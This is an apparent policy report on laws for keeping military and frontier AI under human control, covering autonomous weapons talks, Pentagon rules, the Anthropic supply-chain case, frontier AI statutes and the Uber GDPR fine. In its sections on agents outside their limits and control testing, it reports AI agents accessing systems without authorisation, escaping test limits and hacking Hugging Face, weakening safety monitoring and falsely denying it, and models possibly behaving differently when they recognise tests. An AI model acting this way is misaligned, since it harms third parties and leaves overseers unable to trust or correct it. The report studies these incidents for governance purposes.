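The treaty's parties met in Geneva in November to decide whether to start negotiating binding rules. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that they instead gave the expert group until the end of 2028 to draft an instrument, and postponed deciding whether it would be legally binding. The United States wanted voluntary norms, while Russia argued that the existing laws of war already cover these weapons. Seven states, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, pressed for a binding protocol, and campaigners counted 98 states that supported one or were open to it.

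The convention works by consensus, so a single objection can block a proposal. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026), who supports a treaty, describes how the text changed on the last night. At the start of the week, a majority supported a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By 2 a.m. on Saturday, the proposal was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3:30 a.m., "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the other phrase had been removed.

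Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called the result a significant step forward. The experts' previous mandate was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging" its nature (United Nations, 2025). They may now draft the instrument itself, which is some progress, but whether it will be legally binding is still undecided.

Supporters could also use Article 8 of the convention, which lets a majority of its parties, at least 65, call a negotiating conference open to all states, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups. Or they could negotiate a separate treaty outside the convention, as the states that banned anti-personnel landmines did in 1997. The United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine treaty, though it made the weapon much less acceptable elsewhere. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have since left it because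 they fear a Russian attack. A treaty on autonomous weapons without the main military powers might have a similar history, and would do least to restrain the states with the most advanced weapons.

### What the Pentagon requires of itself

Directive 3000.09 (Department of Defense, 2023) is the most specific text for American forces. Developers must design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The weapons must also undergo realistic testing. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a human in the loop. It requires two senior reviews of the autonomous weapons it covers, one before formal development and one before the forces may use the weapon. The deputy secretary of defense can waive either review if there is an urgent military need (Breaking Defense, 2023). The directive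 doesn't apply to cyber weapons (CNAS, 2023).

*New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed*, from Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, objects that nobody has made clear what an "appropriate" level is. The criticism is fair if the directive is judged as a legal standard, because an officer could call almost any arrangement appropriate. The directive's reviews are more useful than the phrase because an official who withholds approval can stop a programme before anyone uses the weapon, which no court is likely to do.

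The department can rewrite the directive, however. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, ordered it to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, to ensure "deliberate adoption" of systems that respect the chain of command. As of late September, the department had not released an update. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth how a hurried revision would prevent friendly fire and protect civilians, and whether the unit responsible for autonomous warfare had any staff working on civilian harm. By law, the department must tell Congress within 30 days if it changes the directive, and must report every year until 2029 on the autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. Congress can therefore find out about a weaker rule, but it would have to pass a statute to reverse it.

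Internal supervision also needs staff. The Pentagon office that oversees responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). Meanwhile, the department is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command. In December, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the command's planners had short deadlines.

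### Nuclear launch

Congress has legislated on human control of nuclear weapons, but weakly. The defence authorisation act of December 2024 declares it American policy that AI should not compromise the principle of "requiring positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. A 2023 bill that Congress did not pass would have denied federal money for any launch by an autonomous system without meaningful human control. A spending ban would have had more force than a statement of policy, because officials who violate one break the law and can be prosecuted. In November 2024 presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but this political commitment creates no legal duty.

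The 2024 provision mainly protects human control over the last steps, when officers carry out the order. Software could still assess whether missiles are on their way and recommend a response, and a president with ten minutes to decide might have little else to go on. American practice also gives the president sole authority to order a launch, so a launch can be fully under human control without any other elected official having a say.

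| Rule | Whom it binds | What it requires of people | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing laws of war | States and individual fighters | Attack only lawful targets, take precautions, avoid excessive civilian harm | Other states; criminal courts that have jurisdiction |
| UN expert report of September 2026 | Nobody | Human control and judgement | Nobody |
| Directive 3000.09 | Defense Department staff | Appropriate levels of human judgment | The department's own leaders |
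| Nuclear provision of 2024 | States a policy for the US government | A positive human action to carry out the president's decision | Congress, by political pressure or a new law |

### Anthropic and the supply-chain-risk designation

The most important American court case about human control of military AI began as a contract dispute. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, supplied the Defense Department under an agreement worth up to $200 million, but would not allow its models to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that the department's AI contracts permit any lawful use. Anthropic kept both limits. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models were too unreliable to run weapons without people, and warned that AI could combine scattered data, which the government may lawfully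 buy, into a detailed picture of anyone's life. Officials replied that they planned neither use, and that a contractor could not choose which lawful operations the armed forces carry out.

The talks failed on 27 February. President Donald Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon formally did so in early March. Congress had created this power to keep adversaries from sabotaging or spying on military systems. The designation threatened Anthropic's business with every company that works for the Pentagon. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on the day Anthropic's talks failed.

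Anthropic sued in San Francisco and also in the federal appeal court in Washington, because the department had relied on a second statute whose use only that court can review. Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked the government's measures on 26 March, and the government appealed. In April the Washington court refused to suspend the designation under the second statute while it considered the case. Lin ruled for Anthropic in August, finding that the company's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and that the designation was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*).

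Her ruling rests on free speech, due process and administrative law. The government may not punish a company for publicly criticising it. It must give notice and a chance to respond before it imposes a penalty like the one in this case, and it must stay within the powers Congress granted. None of these grounds requires people to be kept in control of weapons. A company that refused to sell to the military for commercial reasons, and faced the same retaliation for saying so, could have made much the same case. If the department had quietly let the contract end and bought from a competitor, Anthropic would have had little to sue over. The judgment also gives no rights to people whom an autonomous weapon might harm.

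### May a supplier limit what an army does?

Those who defend Anthropic's terms point out that the law contains few specific limits on these uses. A supplier's refusal creates another opportunity to object, and to do so in public, which secret programmes seldom allow. An elected government can still act, because it can buy elsewhere. Engineers may also know better than officials how often their model fails.

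The government argues that voters elect the president and Congress, but not Amodei. A company that can set limits on surveillance could later set limits on the defence of an ally, or change its terms in the middle of a war. This is a serious objection on the republican account of freedom, since people who depend on a company's continuing goodwill are still in its power. The June memorandum therefore requires the security agencies to ensure that no commercial entity can prevent the use of an AI system on which forces depend, disable it, or materially modify it without government approval. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, subject to temporary waivers. *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), an alert from the law firm Crowell & Moring, interprets this as aimed at AI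 companies that want to limit how the government uses their products.

The memorandum treats two kinds of company power as one, though a legislature could treat them differently. A government has good reason to forbid a company from being able to switch off a model during a battle, since that can endanger soldiers. But a company that states before signing which work it won't do leaves the government free to plan around the refusal, which is hard to describe as displacing elected government. Such terms are still a poor substitute for law, because they protect the public only while the company holds to them and the department has no equally good supplier. If Congress thinks these two uses should be off limits, it can prohibit them for every supplier and for software the Pentagon writes itself.

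### A 72-hour notice to the legislature

Malik and colleagues propose a duty that would let legislators see particular decisions. It covers only offensive cyber operations that might affect civilian infrastructure, and would work as follows:

1. The executive authorises a system that can start cyber operations without a person approving each one as it happens. Purely defensive tools are exempt.
2. Within 72 hours of that authorisation, it notifies a legislative committee cleared to see secret material. The notice confirms that the executive has established which unit deployed the system and who commanded it, and that someone assessed whether the likely harm was proportionate. It also identifies the targets and the foreseeable side effects.
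3. The committee may question, in closed session, the technical staff who carried out the internal review.
4. The committee publishes a finding, with secret details removed.

The third step is meant to prevent empty compliance. Officials who never examined the authorisation could still write a reassuring summary, but they would struggle to answer questions about it consistently. Malik and colleagues accept that this is an inference from the design that has not been tested directly, and that legislators tend to neglect oversight that takes a lot of work.

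American law already requires the defense secretary to notify Congress's defense committees in writing within 48 hours of a sensitive military operation, such as an attempt to kill or capture a named person. The same deadline applies to sensitive military cyber operations, which would ordinarily include an attack on a foreign power grid. Only cyber operations outside the sensitive category can wait for a quarterly briefing. Malik and colleagues leave out the 48-hour cyber requirement and argue that the committees learn of military cyber operations only in those briefings. Their proposal would therefore change less in the United States than they suggest. It would mainly count the deadline from authorisation instead of from the operation, and add the questioning of staff and a published finding.

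Other democracies would find this harder. Malik and colleagues compared oversight bodies in six countries and concluded that only the two US congressional intelligence committees might lawfully receive such a notice now, and only for operations run under intelligence powers. In Britain, the Intelligence and Security Committee can normally examine a particular operation only if it and the prime minister agree that the operation is over. Australian law excludes particular operations from review altogether. Legislatures gained access to secrets partly by promising not to interfere in current operations. Canada has a workable compromise. A minister can block a review that would harm a current operation but must give reasons, and the block ends when the operation does. Malik and colleagues would add a duty to hand over the record at the start.

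Malik and colleagues have thin historical evidence for the scheme. Of their three past cases, the American-Israeli Stuxnet attack on Iran's nuclear programme is the only one in which a notice might have reached an independent legislature. The others are Russia's NotPetya attack, which did an estimated $10 billion of damage, and China's Volt Typhoon campaign, and they concede that China has no body that could use a notice. A program can spread across a network in minutes, so a notice three days later would come too late to stop it. The notice would still ensure that somebody outside the executive has a record before the people involved agree on what happened. If the executive had to give notice only after completing an internal finding, it could avoid the duty by never completing one. Malik and colleagues would therefore tie the duty to the authorisation itself.

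### AI agents that refuse unlawful orders

A notice depends on officials who obey the law. *Law-Following AI* (2025), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, addresses the case where they don't. Human soldiers and civil servants can refuse a criminal order, partly because they fear prison. AI agents have no such fear, and a ruler who replaced these people with obedient agents would remove one of the obstacles to a coup. The paper proposes that the law place duties on AI agents themselves, without giving them rights, and that developers build agents to refuse actions that would break those duties. Governments would have to show that an agent follows the law before giving it sensitive work.

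Suppose a defence minister orders an AI agent to use drones to keep members of parliament out of their chamber before a vote. A law-following agent would refuse, even if the minister had every password. Its refusal would not depend on a court acting in time or on the minister fearing discovery. The agent's log would also provide evidence of the order.

The main objection is that somebody has to decide what the law is. If the agent accepts the opinion of the government's own lawyers, a determined minister will get a convenient opinion, as American officials did in 2002 to justify torturing prisoners. If the agent accepts the developer's interpretation, a company gains the veto that the June memorandum is meant to prevent. If the agent relies on its own, soldiers' lives and policy may depend on a legal judgement that no voter or judge has approved. Courts have the best claim to decide, but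 they usually rule months later, and in military cases they sometimes refuse to rule.

Restricting refusal to clear cases answers much of this objection. American soldiers must obey lawful orders, and courts expect them to recognise a patently illegal one, such as an order to shoot prisoners. A legislature could list comparable acts for machines to refuse, including using force to stop parliament from meeting or to defy a court's final order. The list would exclude an emergency curfew of doubtful legality, which people would have to contest in the usual ways. The list would not help when someone lies to the machine. A minister could falsely claim that armed men had seized the parliament, and an enemy could fake evidence that a lawful attack would hit a hospital.

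Mistaken refusals would also outnumber correct ones if unlawful orders are rare. If ten of 100,000 orders are clearly unlawful, an agent that refuses 99% of those and 0.1% of the rest will stop about ten crimes and about 100 lawful operations. Commanders would soon demand an override. That override would defeat the safeguard if the minister who gave the order controlled it, so the decision would have to go to someone outside the chain of command, such as a duty military judge who can answer within minutes.

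The June memorandum requires military AI to comply with applicable law, which a trained refusal could help to achieve. But it also requires systems to be "steerable" and bars suppliers from being able to prevent their use, and a department could cite both provisions to have the refusal removed. A statute that relied on agents trained to refuse would have to forbid that removal and require a second body's consent to any retraining that affects the refusal, because anyone who can retrain an agent without such consent can also decide which orders it obeys.

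## Can law keep the most capable AI systems under human control?

Limits on who may retrain a military agent protect the public only if training makes the agent behave as intended. Developers can't yet guarantee this for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A benefits agency that loses in court can switch off its software, but a developer that can't reliably direct or stop its system might be unable to obey a court order. The people harmed might have no connection with the developer and no decision to appeal. The law therefore has to prevent such harm, using evidence that the developer mostly holds.

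### Agents outside their limits

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching the cost of Australian health care got into non-public parts of a government portal for Medicare statistics. According to Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026), OpenAI said the agent had accessed aggregate statistics and internal file names. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said it had also written files to an internal server. Neither OpenAI nor the government found evidence that it had opened patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and texts, describes delays within the Australian government too.

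A month later, several OpenAI agents being tested escaped their limits by communicating through an unsanctioned message board, then hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. The House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter from the chair of its science committee, asked the British government whether voluntary commitments were still enough after this incident. In October OpenAI described two more cases, in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so.

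Nobody has reported an injury from these incidents, and evading its limits for a while does not make an agent unstoppable. But developers rely on monitoring to notice when they are losing control of an agent, so agents that weaken the monitoring are a more serious sign than the small amount of damage suggests.

Such behaviour is also hard to find afterwards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and missed one of the four cases. It then scanned about 481 million and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. A person would have needed about 77 working years to review those 9.2 million at one minute each, so the people responsible for a frontier model already depend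 on AI for much of the monitoring.

### How reliable is a developer's own risk report?

In August 2026 Anthropic published a report that rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its own models as low. A model is misaligned when it pursues aims its developer did not intend. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, assessed this part of the report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). METR agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also suggested that its monitoring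 was weaker than the published evidence implied.

If a model is safe mostly because it isn't very capable, the next model may not be safe. A regulator who had only the public report would also have thought the monitoring was better than it was.

Jurkovic and colleagues based their review on Anthropic's internal report alone, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it redacted nothing. A second review in November drew on much more of the company's private data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again found the risk low, but called it plausible that the models had already crossed an early-warning threshold that Anthropic had set for automating AI research. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for the same ability among the recent changes to the company's safety policy. Anthropic also judged whether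 its models had crossed the threshold and decided how much outsiders could see.

### What current law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model it uses internally evades oversight. SB 53 doesn't set a minimum standard for these measures. For example, a company that promises to halt a model if it fails a shutdown test must keep that promise, but the law doesn't require the company to make it.

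Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California's emergency services office within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to subvert monitoring counts even if no one is injured, but only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The Medicare breach would probably not have qualified, and even if it had, the report would have gone to California rather than the Australian government.

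New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027 and give developers 72 hours to report an incident. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 also banned developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which was the closest either state came to requiring control itself. Governor Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing to amendments that removed the ban.

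The EU's AI Act goes further. It presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The provider must test the model, assess and mitigate the risks, secure it against theft and report serious incidents. The preamble lists problems of control among those risks. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand access to a model, order the provider to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw the model from the market. But the Act doesn't state how controllable a model must be. Companies that sign the accompanying code of practice agree not to proceed if the risk is unacceptable under criteria they write themselves.

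| Law | Must people be able to control the model? | What must the developer disclose? | Can an authority block it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Only as far as the developer's own framework promises | Framework, model reports, incidents | No power to approve or refuse a release |
| RAISE Act | Only as far as the developer's own framework promises | Framework, model reports, incidents | No power to approve or refuse a release |
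| EU AI Act | The provider must mitigate the risk, with no fixed standard | Documentation on request; serious incidents | Yes, the Commission can restrict or withdraw it |

LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* points out that even the EU's reporting duty can leave out model misconduct that does no physical damage, because the Act defines a serious incident by the harm an AI system causes. The Commission's guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches involving the model. This helps because the Commission is the only enforcer, but a court could find that the guidelines go beyond the Act's text.

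The FRONTIER Act, a proposed US federal law, would close this gap. Its definition makes loss of control reportable even if nobody suffers harm, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill. The commentary criticizes the bill because the government would see a lot but could still act only on large events.

### What two British committees propose

Britain has no statute on frontier models. Its AI Security Institute (AISI) tests them only with developers' agreement, and regulators cannot stop a release, as the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) explains. In September this committee of MPs and peers recommended requiring approval before anyone supplies or uses a high-risk system, and banning the most dangerous systems. Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*,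 quotes the key passage, which covers very powerful systems that risk widespread and very serious harm, "including the capacity to evade effective human control".

The ban would cover developing such systems as well as supplying them. This is sensible, because the agents that hacked Hugging Face did so during testing, before a rule about release would have applied. The word "effective" is a harder problem. Agents that escaped a test arguably evaded control already, so a strict reading might outlaw models that millions of people use. If the ban instead covered only systems that nobody could ever shut down, it would apply too late. The committee leaves the list of prohibited practices to a public consultation.

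In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identified ten gaps in British law. Five concern what a developer must do or prove before release:

- nobody has defined which harms and risks are acceptable;
- the state has no legal right of access to models;
- nobody independent has to verify safety claims;
- controls on training, containment and internal use are too weak;
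- developers need not produce safety evidence before release.

The committee also wants stronger safeguards for irreversible releases, mandatory incident reports, a power to restrict or halt deployment, better routes to compensation, and protection for whistleblowers. The right of access and the power to halt matter most for human control, because officials need access to check a developer's account and the power to halt deployment if they disagree with it.

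The AI minister told Parliament in October that Britain could not rely solely on companies to assess their own risks (Narayan, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). He announced a specialist team for major incidents involving AI agents and promised to consider changes to a cybersecurity bill. The government missed the 14 November deadline for its reply to the human rights committee, and campaigners complained about the delay in the Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026).

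On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a frontier AI law. He said that compulsory testing before release would be counter-productive and that Britain might lose access to the best models (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*). Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. In 2024 the previous prime minister's government had promised to legislate for the most powerful models.

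### The lawsuit to halt development

On 12 November, four American nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, asked a San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). Legislatures have not imposed such a freeze. The complaint relies heavily on the companies' own warnings that their technology could destroy humanity.

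The plaintiffs rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. A practice is "unlawful" if it breaks another law, and it can be "unfair" even if no other law forbids it. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the complaint lists five practices as unlawful, including building superintelligence and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems. The statute suits such a case because it lets a court order a company to stop a practice without waiting for a catastrophe.

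No court has ruled yet, and the plaintiffs face several obstacles. A private plaintiff must have lost money or property because of the challenged practice. California's Supreme Court made this requirement easier for nonprofits to meet in 2023, when it held that an organisation can qualify by diverting staff time to counter the practice. The companies will probably argue that SB 53 regulates frontier development and so implicitly allows it to continue. That argument is not conclusive, because a statute that requires safety plans doesn't expressly permit everything the plans describe. A bigger obstacle is that Californian judges can decline to decide questions of complex economic policy under the statute the plaintiffs rely on, and whether an entire industry should stop is plainly such a question.

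### Can a regulator test for control?

There is no agreed test of whether people can control a model. A regulator might give a model 3,000 tasks in which it could disable its own monitoring. If the model never does, the regulator can be about 95% confident that it would do so in fewer than one in 1,000 such tasks. But if agents running on that model had a million such opportunities a day, they could still disable their monitoring nearly 1,000 times a day. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million, the regulator would need about three million trials without a failure.

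These figures are valid only if a model behaves the same way in tests as at work. Anthropic acknowledges as a limitation of its risk report that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test could pass all three million trials. It is also dangerous for a model to mistake real work for a test. In Anthropic's four incidents, the models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to real systems.

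A statute can avoid some of this difficulty by requiring controls that don't depend on the model's cooperation. Inspectors can check whether an agent has passwords it doesn't need, whether it can edit its own logs, whether its test network has no outside connection, and whether staff can shut it down within a set time. Such a check might have caught the configuration error. But these checks will become less reassuring as models improve at hacking. Constantin notes that two OpenAI tools broke AISI's hardest hacking test in five hours.

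When the evidence about a model's risk is inconclusive, the type of legal power determines whether the model is released. In October, METR judged that the risk was probably low but that the developer's report was not enough to rule out misalignment confidently. On that evidence, a strict approval rule would block the release because the developer has not proved the model safe, while a power to halt would let it go ahead because the regulator has not proved it dangerous. Prior approval is easier to justify for a model that could cause irreversible harm than for a modest update to a model that people have used for a year.

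### Foreign developers, open weights and delay

Reynolds's argument about access has some force because American and Chinese companies build most of the leading models, and Britain is a smaller market than the EU. Constantin adds that officials also fear AISI would lose its early access to American models if Britain created a new regulator. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* calls for a narrow frontier law but would keep AISI out of enforcement to preserve developers' trust. That seems better than having no law, since a separate regulator could license models while AISI tests them. Both sides are guessing about whether companies would give up British customers rather than submit to tests. The EU already imposes duties on foreign providers.

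A more basic limit of conditions on sale is that an agent can break into a country's computers even if nobody there has bought it. Even if Australia had required a licence for frontier models, an unlicensed agent elsewhere could still have reached the Medicare portal.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are even harder to control. A regulator can order a company to withdraw a model from its servers but can't recall copies from thousands of private computers. Users can also retrain a copy to remove its safeguards. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee therefore wants stronger safeguards before irreversible releases. That could work for a British or American developer, but Chinese companies publish many of these models, and if Britain refused to allow them, it would mainly affect the businesses that use them openly.

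Delaying new models also does harm. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee cites estimates that AI could add up to £38 billion a year to British output. If a six-month approval process held back all of that, it would cost up to £19 billion. The real figure would be much lower, because businesses could keep using existing models while a regulator examined the new one. Delay could also hurt security teams that need the newest models to find weaknesses before attackers do, so a regulator might let them use a model early under supervision. The committee responds that people won't adopt AI they don't trust. This is plausible, although more than a billion people already use AI.

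### Who would answer to voters?

In California, the developer mostly sets the threshold for acceptable risk, and so decides it for everyone exposed to that risk. Meanwhile, the federal government has begun to intervene without a statute. The advocacy group ARI (2026) wrote in August that the Trump administration was regularly preventing releases of frontier models "based on unspecified criteria". Some of those decisions may have been wise, but a company can't comply with criteria it hasn't seen, and voters can't tell whether officials blocked a model because it was dangerous or because it belonged to a political opponent.

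Accountability would hardly be better if a California judge granted the nonprofits' request. Trial judges in the state face elections, but only San Francisco voters could vote out this judge, even though the ruling would halt models used worldwide.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants ministers who answer to Parliament to make the final decision on acceptable risks. In *A blueprint for a federal framework*, OpenAI also calls for "democratic processes". But few legislators can judge a test of model behaviour, and technical rules go out of date within months. The human rights committee would therefore put broad principles in the statute and the detail in codes of practice, which are quicker to change. However, if a code sets the threshold for acceptable risk, the regulator's staff will have chosen how much danger the public must accept.

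Parliament could keep the choice of how much risk to accept by separating it from the measurement of that risk. A minister would propose a limit, such as the highest acceptable chance that a model escapes its developer's control in a year, and both Houses would have to approve it. The regulator would decide which tests count as evidence and whether a particular model passes. It would publish its reasons, which a court could review, and the minister could not overrule it to help a favoured company. Current tests cannot measure a very small probability directly, so the regulator would have to explain how it had estimated one. Voters who thought the limit too loose or too strict would still know which minister had proposed it and how their own MP had voted.

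They would have no such say over models built in the United States or China. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee is collecting evidence for a global convention on AI safety, which it hopes Britain can secure during its G20 presidency in 2027. Ministers would negotiate the thresholds in any such treaty. Under a 2010 act, the House of Commons could block ratification but not amend the text.

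## Who enforces these duties, and what can they order?

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for letting software suspend drivers with no human involvement. *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights* (Gore-Langton, 2026) calls it the second-largest penalty ever issued under the GDPR. The largest concerned data transfers, so this is the largest so far for making decisions without human involvement.

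The case began with complaints by 171 French drivers, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software temporarily deactivated the accounts of drivers it suspected of fraud, such as taking detours to raise the fare. It also temporarily deactivated the accounts of drivers with low customer ratings, and removed some drivers permanently if their ratings stayed low. *Automated decisions* (2026), by the French data protection authority CNIL, describes a "complete absence of human intervention". The Dutch authority found that the practice breached Article 22, the GDPR's limit on solely automated decisions, and that Uber had not told drivers enough about it. Uber has since stopped the practice.

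GDPR fines for such breaches can reach 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (Rijo, 2026) puts Uber's 2025 turnover at about €44.5 billion, so the €825 million fine is 1.85% of turnover and 46% of the maximum.

Uber has appealed, and no court has ruled yet. According to Sterling, in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, the company says that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it never automated permanent removals. It also calls the fine disproportionate because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. Dividing the fine by 126 gives about €6.5 million per driver, but that count covers only one year out of five and excludes drivers suspended for suspected fraud.

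### Why the Uber case succeeded, and why it took six years

One driver with a blocked account can't show how Uber's software works. The Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights group, collected complaints that showed a pattern, and the regulator could then demand Uber's internal records. The legal question was also unusually simple. If a reviewer had spent a few seconds approving each suspension, the regulator would have had to judge how much that reviewer understood and could change.

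The group complained to CNIL in 2020 and added to its complaint in 2021. Uber's European headquarters are in Amsterdam, so EU rules gave the case to the Dutch authority, which started investigating in April 2021, according to Taylor Wessing's *Dutch DPA imposes record breaking fine of EUR 290 million*. The authority dealt with the complaint in three parts. It fined Uber €10 million in 2023 for poor information and €290 million in 2024 for sending drivers' data to the United States, then ruled on the automated decisions. It also had to agree its draft decision with other European regulators.

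The fine goes to the Dutch state, so a driver who lost a month's income in 2018 has received nothing from it. Sterling reports that PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped the drivers, is preparing a class action for compensation.

### Regulators, courts and other enforcers

The Uber case needed a campaign group and two regulators. Other enforcers have different powers, and most depend on someone else to find the problem or act on it.

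| Enforcer | What starts a case | Evidence it can demand | Where it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data protection authority | A complaint or its own suspicion | Internal documents, data, access to premises | Slow cross-border cases, small budgets |
| Market surveillance authority under the AI Act | A complaint, an incident report or an inspection | Technical documents, logs, test data; source code as a last resort | Duties for high-risk systems start only in December 2027 |
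| Court | A claim by someone with standing | Documents relevant to the claim | Cost; usually acts after the harm |
| Collective action | An association or a few lead claimants | The same as in other court cases | Needs funding; each member may receive little |
| Auditor | A legal duty or a contract | Whatever the law or contract allows | Cannot order changes; may depend on the client for work |
| Whistleblower | An employee's decision to speak | None, but may already have the key documents | Retaliation; needs someone else to act |
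| Procurement body | A tender or a renewal | Whatever it makes bidders supply | Loses leverage once the agency depends on the supplier |
| Parliament | Press reports, public anger | Witnesses and papers | A government majority can protect ministers |

Whistleblowers are especially useful for enforcing duties of human control, because staff may know that they have six seconds per case even though the written policy requires careful review. Since August 2026, EU law has protected workers from retaliation for reporting breaches of the AI Act. Procurement bodies can demand evidence before a system affects anyone. For example, a benefits agency could refuse to buy a fraud tool unless the supplier shows how many of the tool's errors trained reviewers catch.

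Legal powers achieve little without staff to use them. On 4 February 2026, three British regulators told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that the Equality Act already covers most discrimination by AI and that they mainly lack capacity, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* (2026). The budget of the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC) has stayed at £17.1 million since 2012, which its chair, Mary-Ann Stephenson, described as equivalent to a 35% cut. Much enforcement is therefore reactive.

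A budget frozen for 14 years is easy to verify, even if regulators have an interest in asking for money. At least 13 British regulators have some responsibility for AI. The witnesses wanted a body to coordinate them, while some committee members preferred a single AI regulator, like the one for medicines. A single regulator would be easier for a claimant to find, but it would need to learn about housing, policing and hiring, which the existing regulators already know.

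### Which remedy helps whom

A court can get a family's rent money back quickly by annulling a decision. But the agency may be free to decide again, and other families harmed by the same fault may each have to bring their own case.

Damages can compensate for losses that annulment can't undo, such as an eviction. The GDPR allows claims for distress as well as financial loss, though the EU's Court of Justice held in 2023 that claimants must prove damage, not just a breach. A driver who lost €600 during a short suspension would rarely find it worth suing alone, but 5,000 drivers with the same claim would together seek €3 million, which might be enough to pay for lawyers and experts.

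Fines are meant to change what organisations do. The AI Act sets three maximum levels for companies, and for larger ones the higher of the two amounts applies:

- €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover for using AI in ways the Act bans;
- €15 million or 3% for breaching most other duties, including the provider's duty to make oversight possible and the deployer's duty to assign competent people;
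- €7.5 million or 1% for giving authorities false or misleading information.

The second level's list of duties leaves out the fundamental rights impact assessment and the claimant's right to an explanation, so any fine for breaching either depends on national law.

An order to stop using a system protects people who have not yet suffered harm. Market surveillance authorities can order a company to correct an AI system or withdraw it from the market. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, accused the pharmacy chain Rite Aid of using a facial recognition system that wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. In 2023, Rite Aid agreed to a five-year ban on using facial recognition for surveillance, and it had to delete the images and the algorithms it had built from them. An order to stop using a system can also harm people who benefit from it, so a regulator should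 first check whether the organisation can do the work another way.

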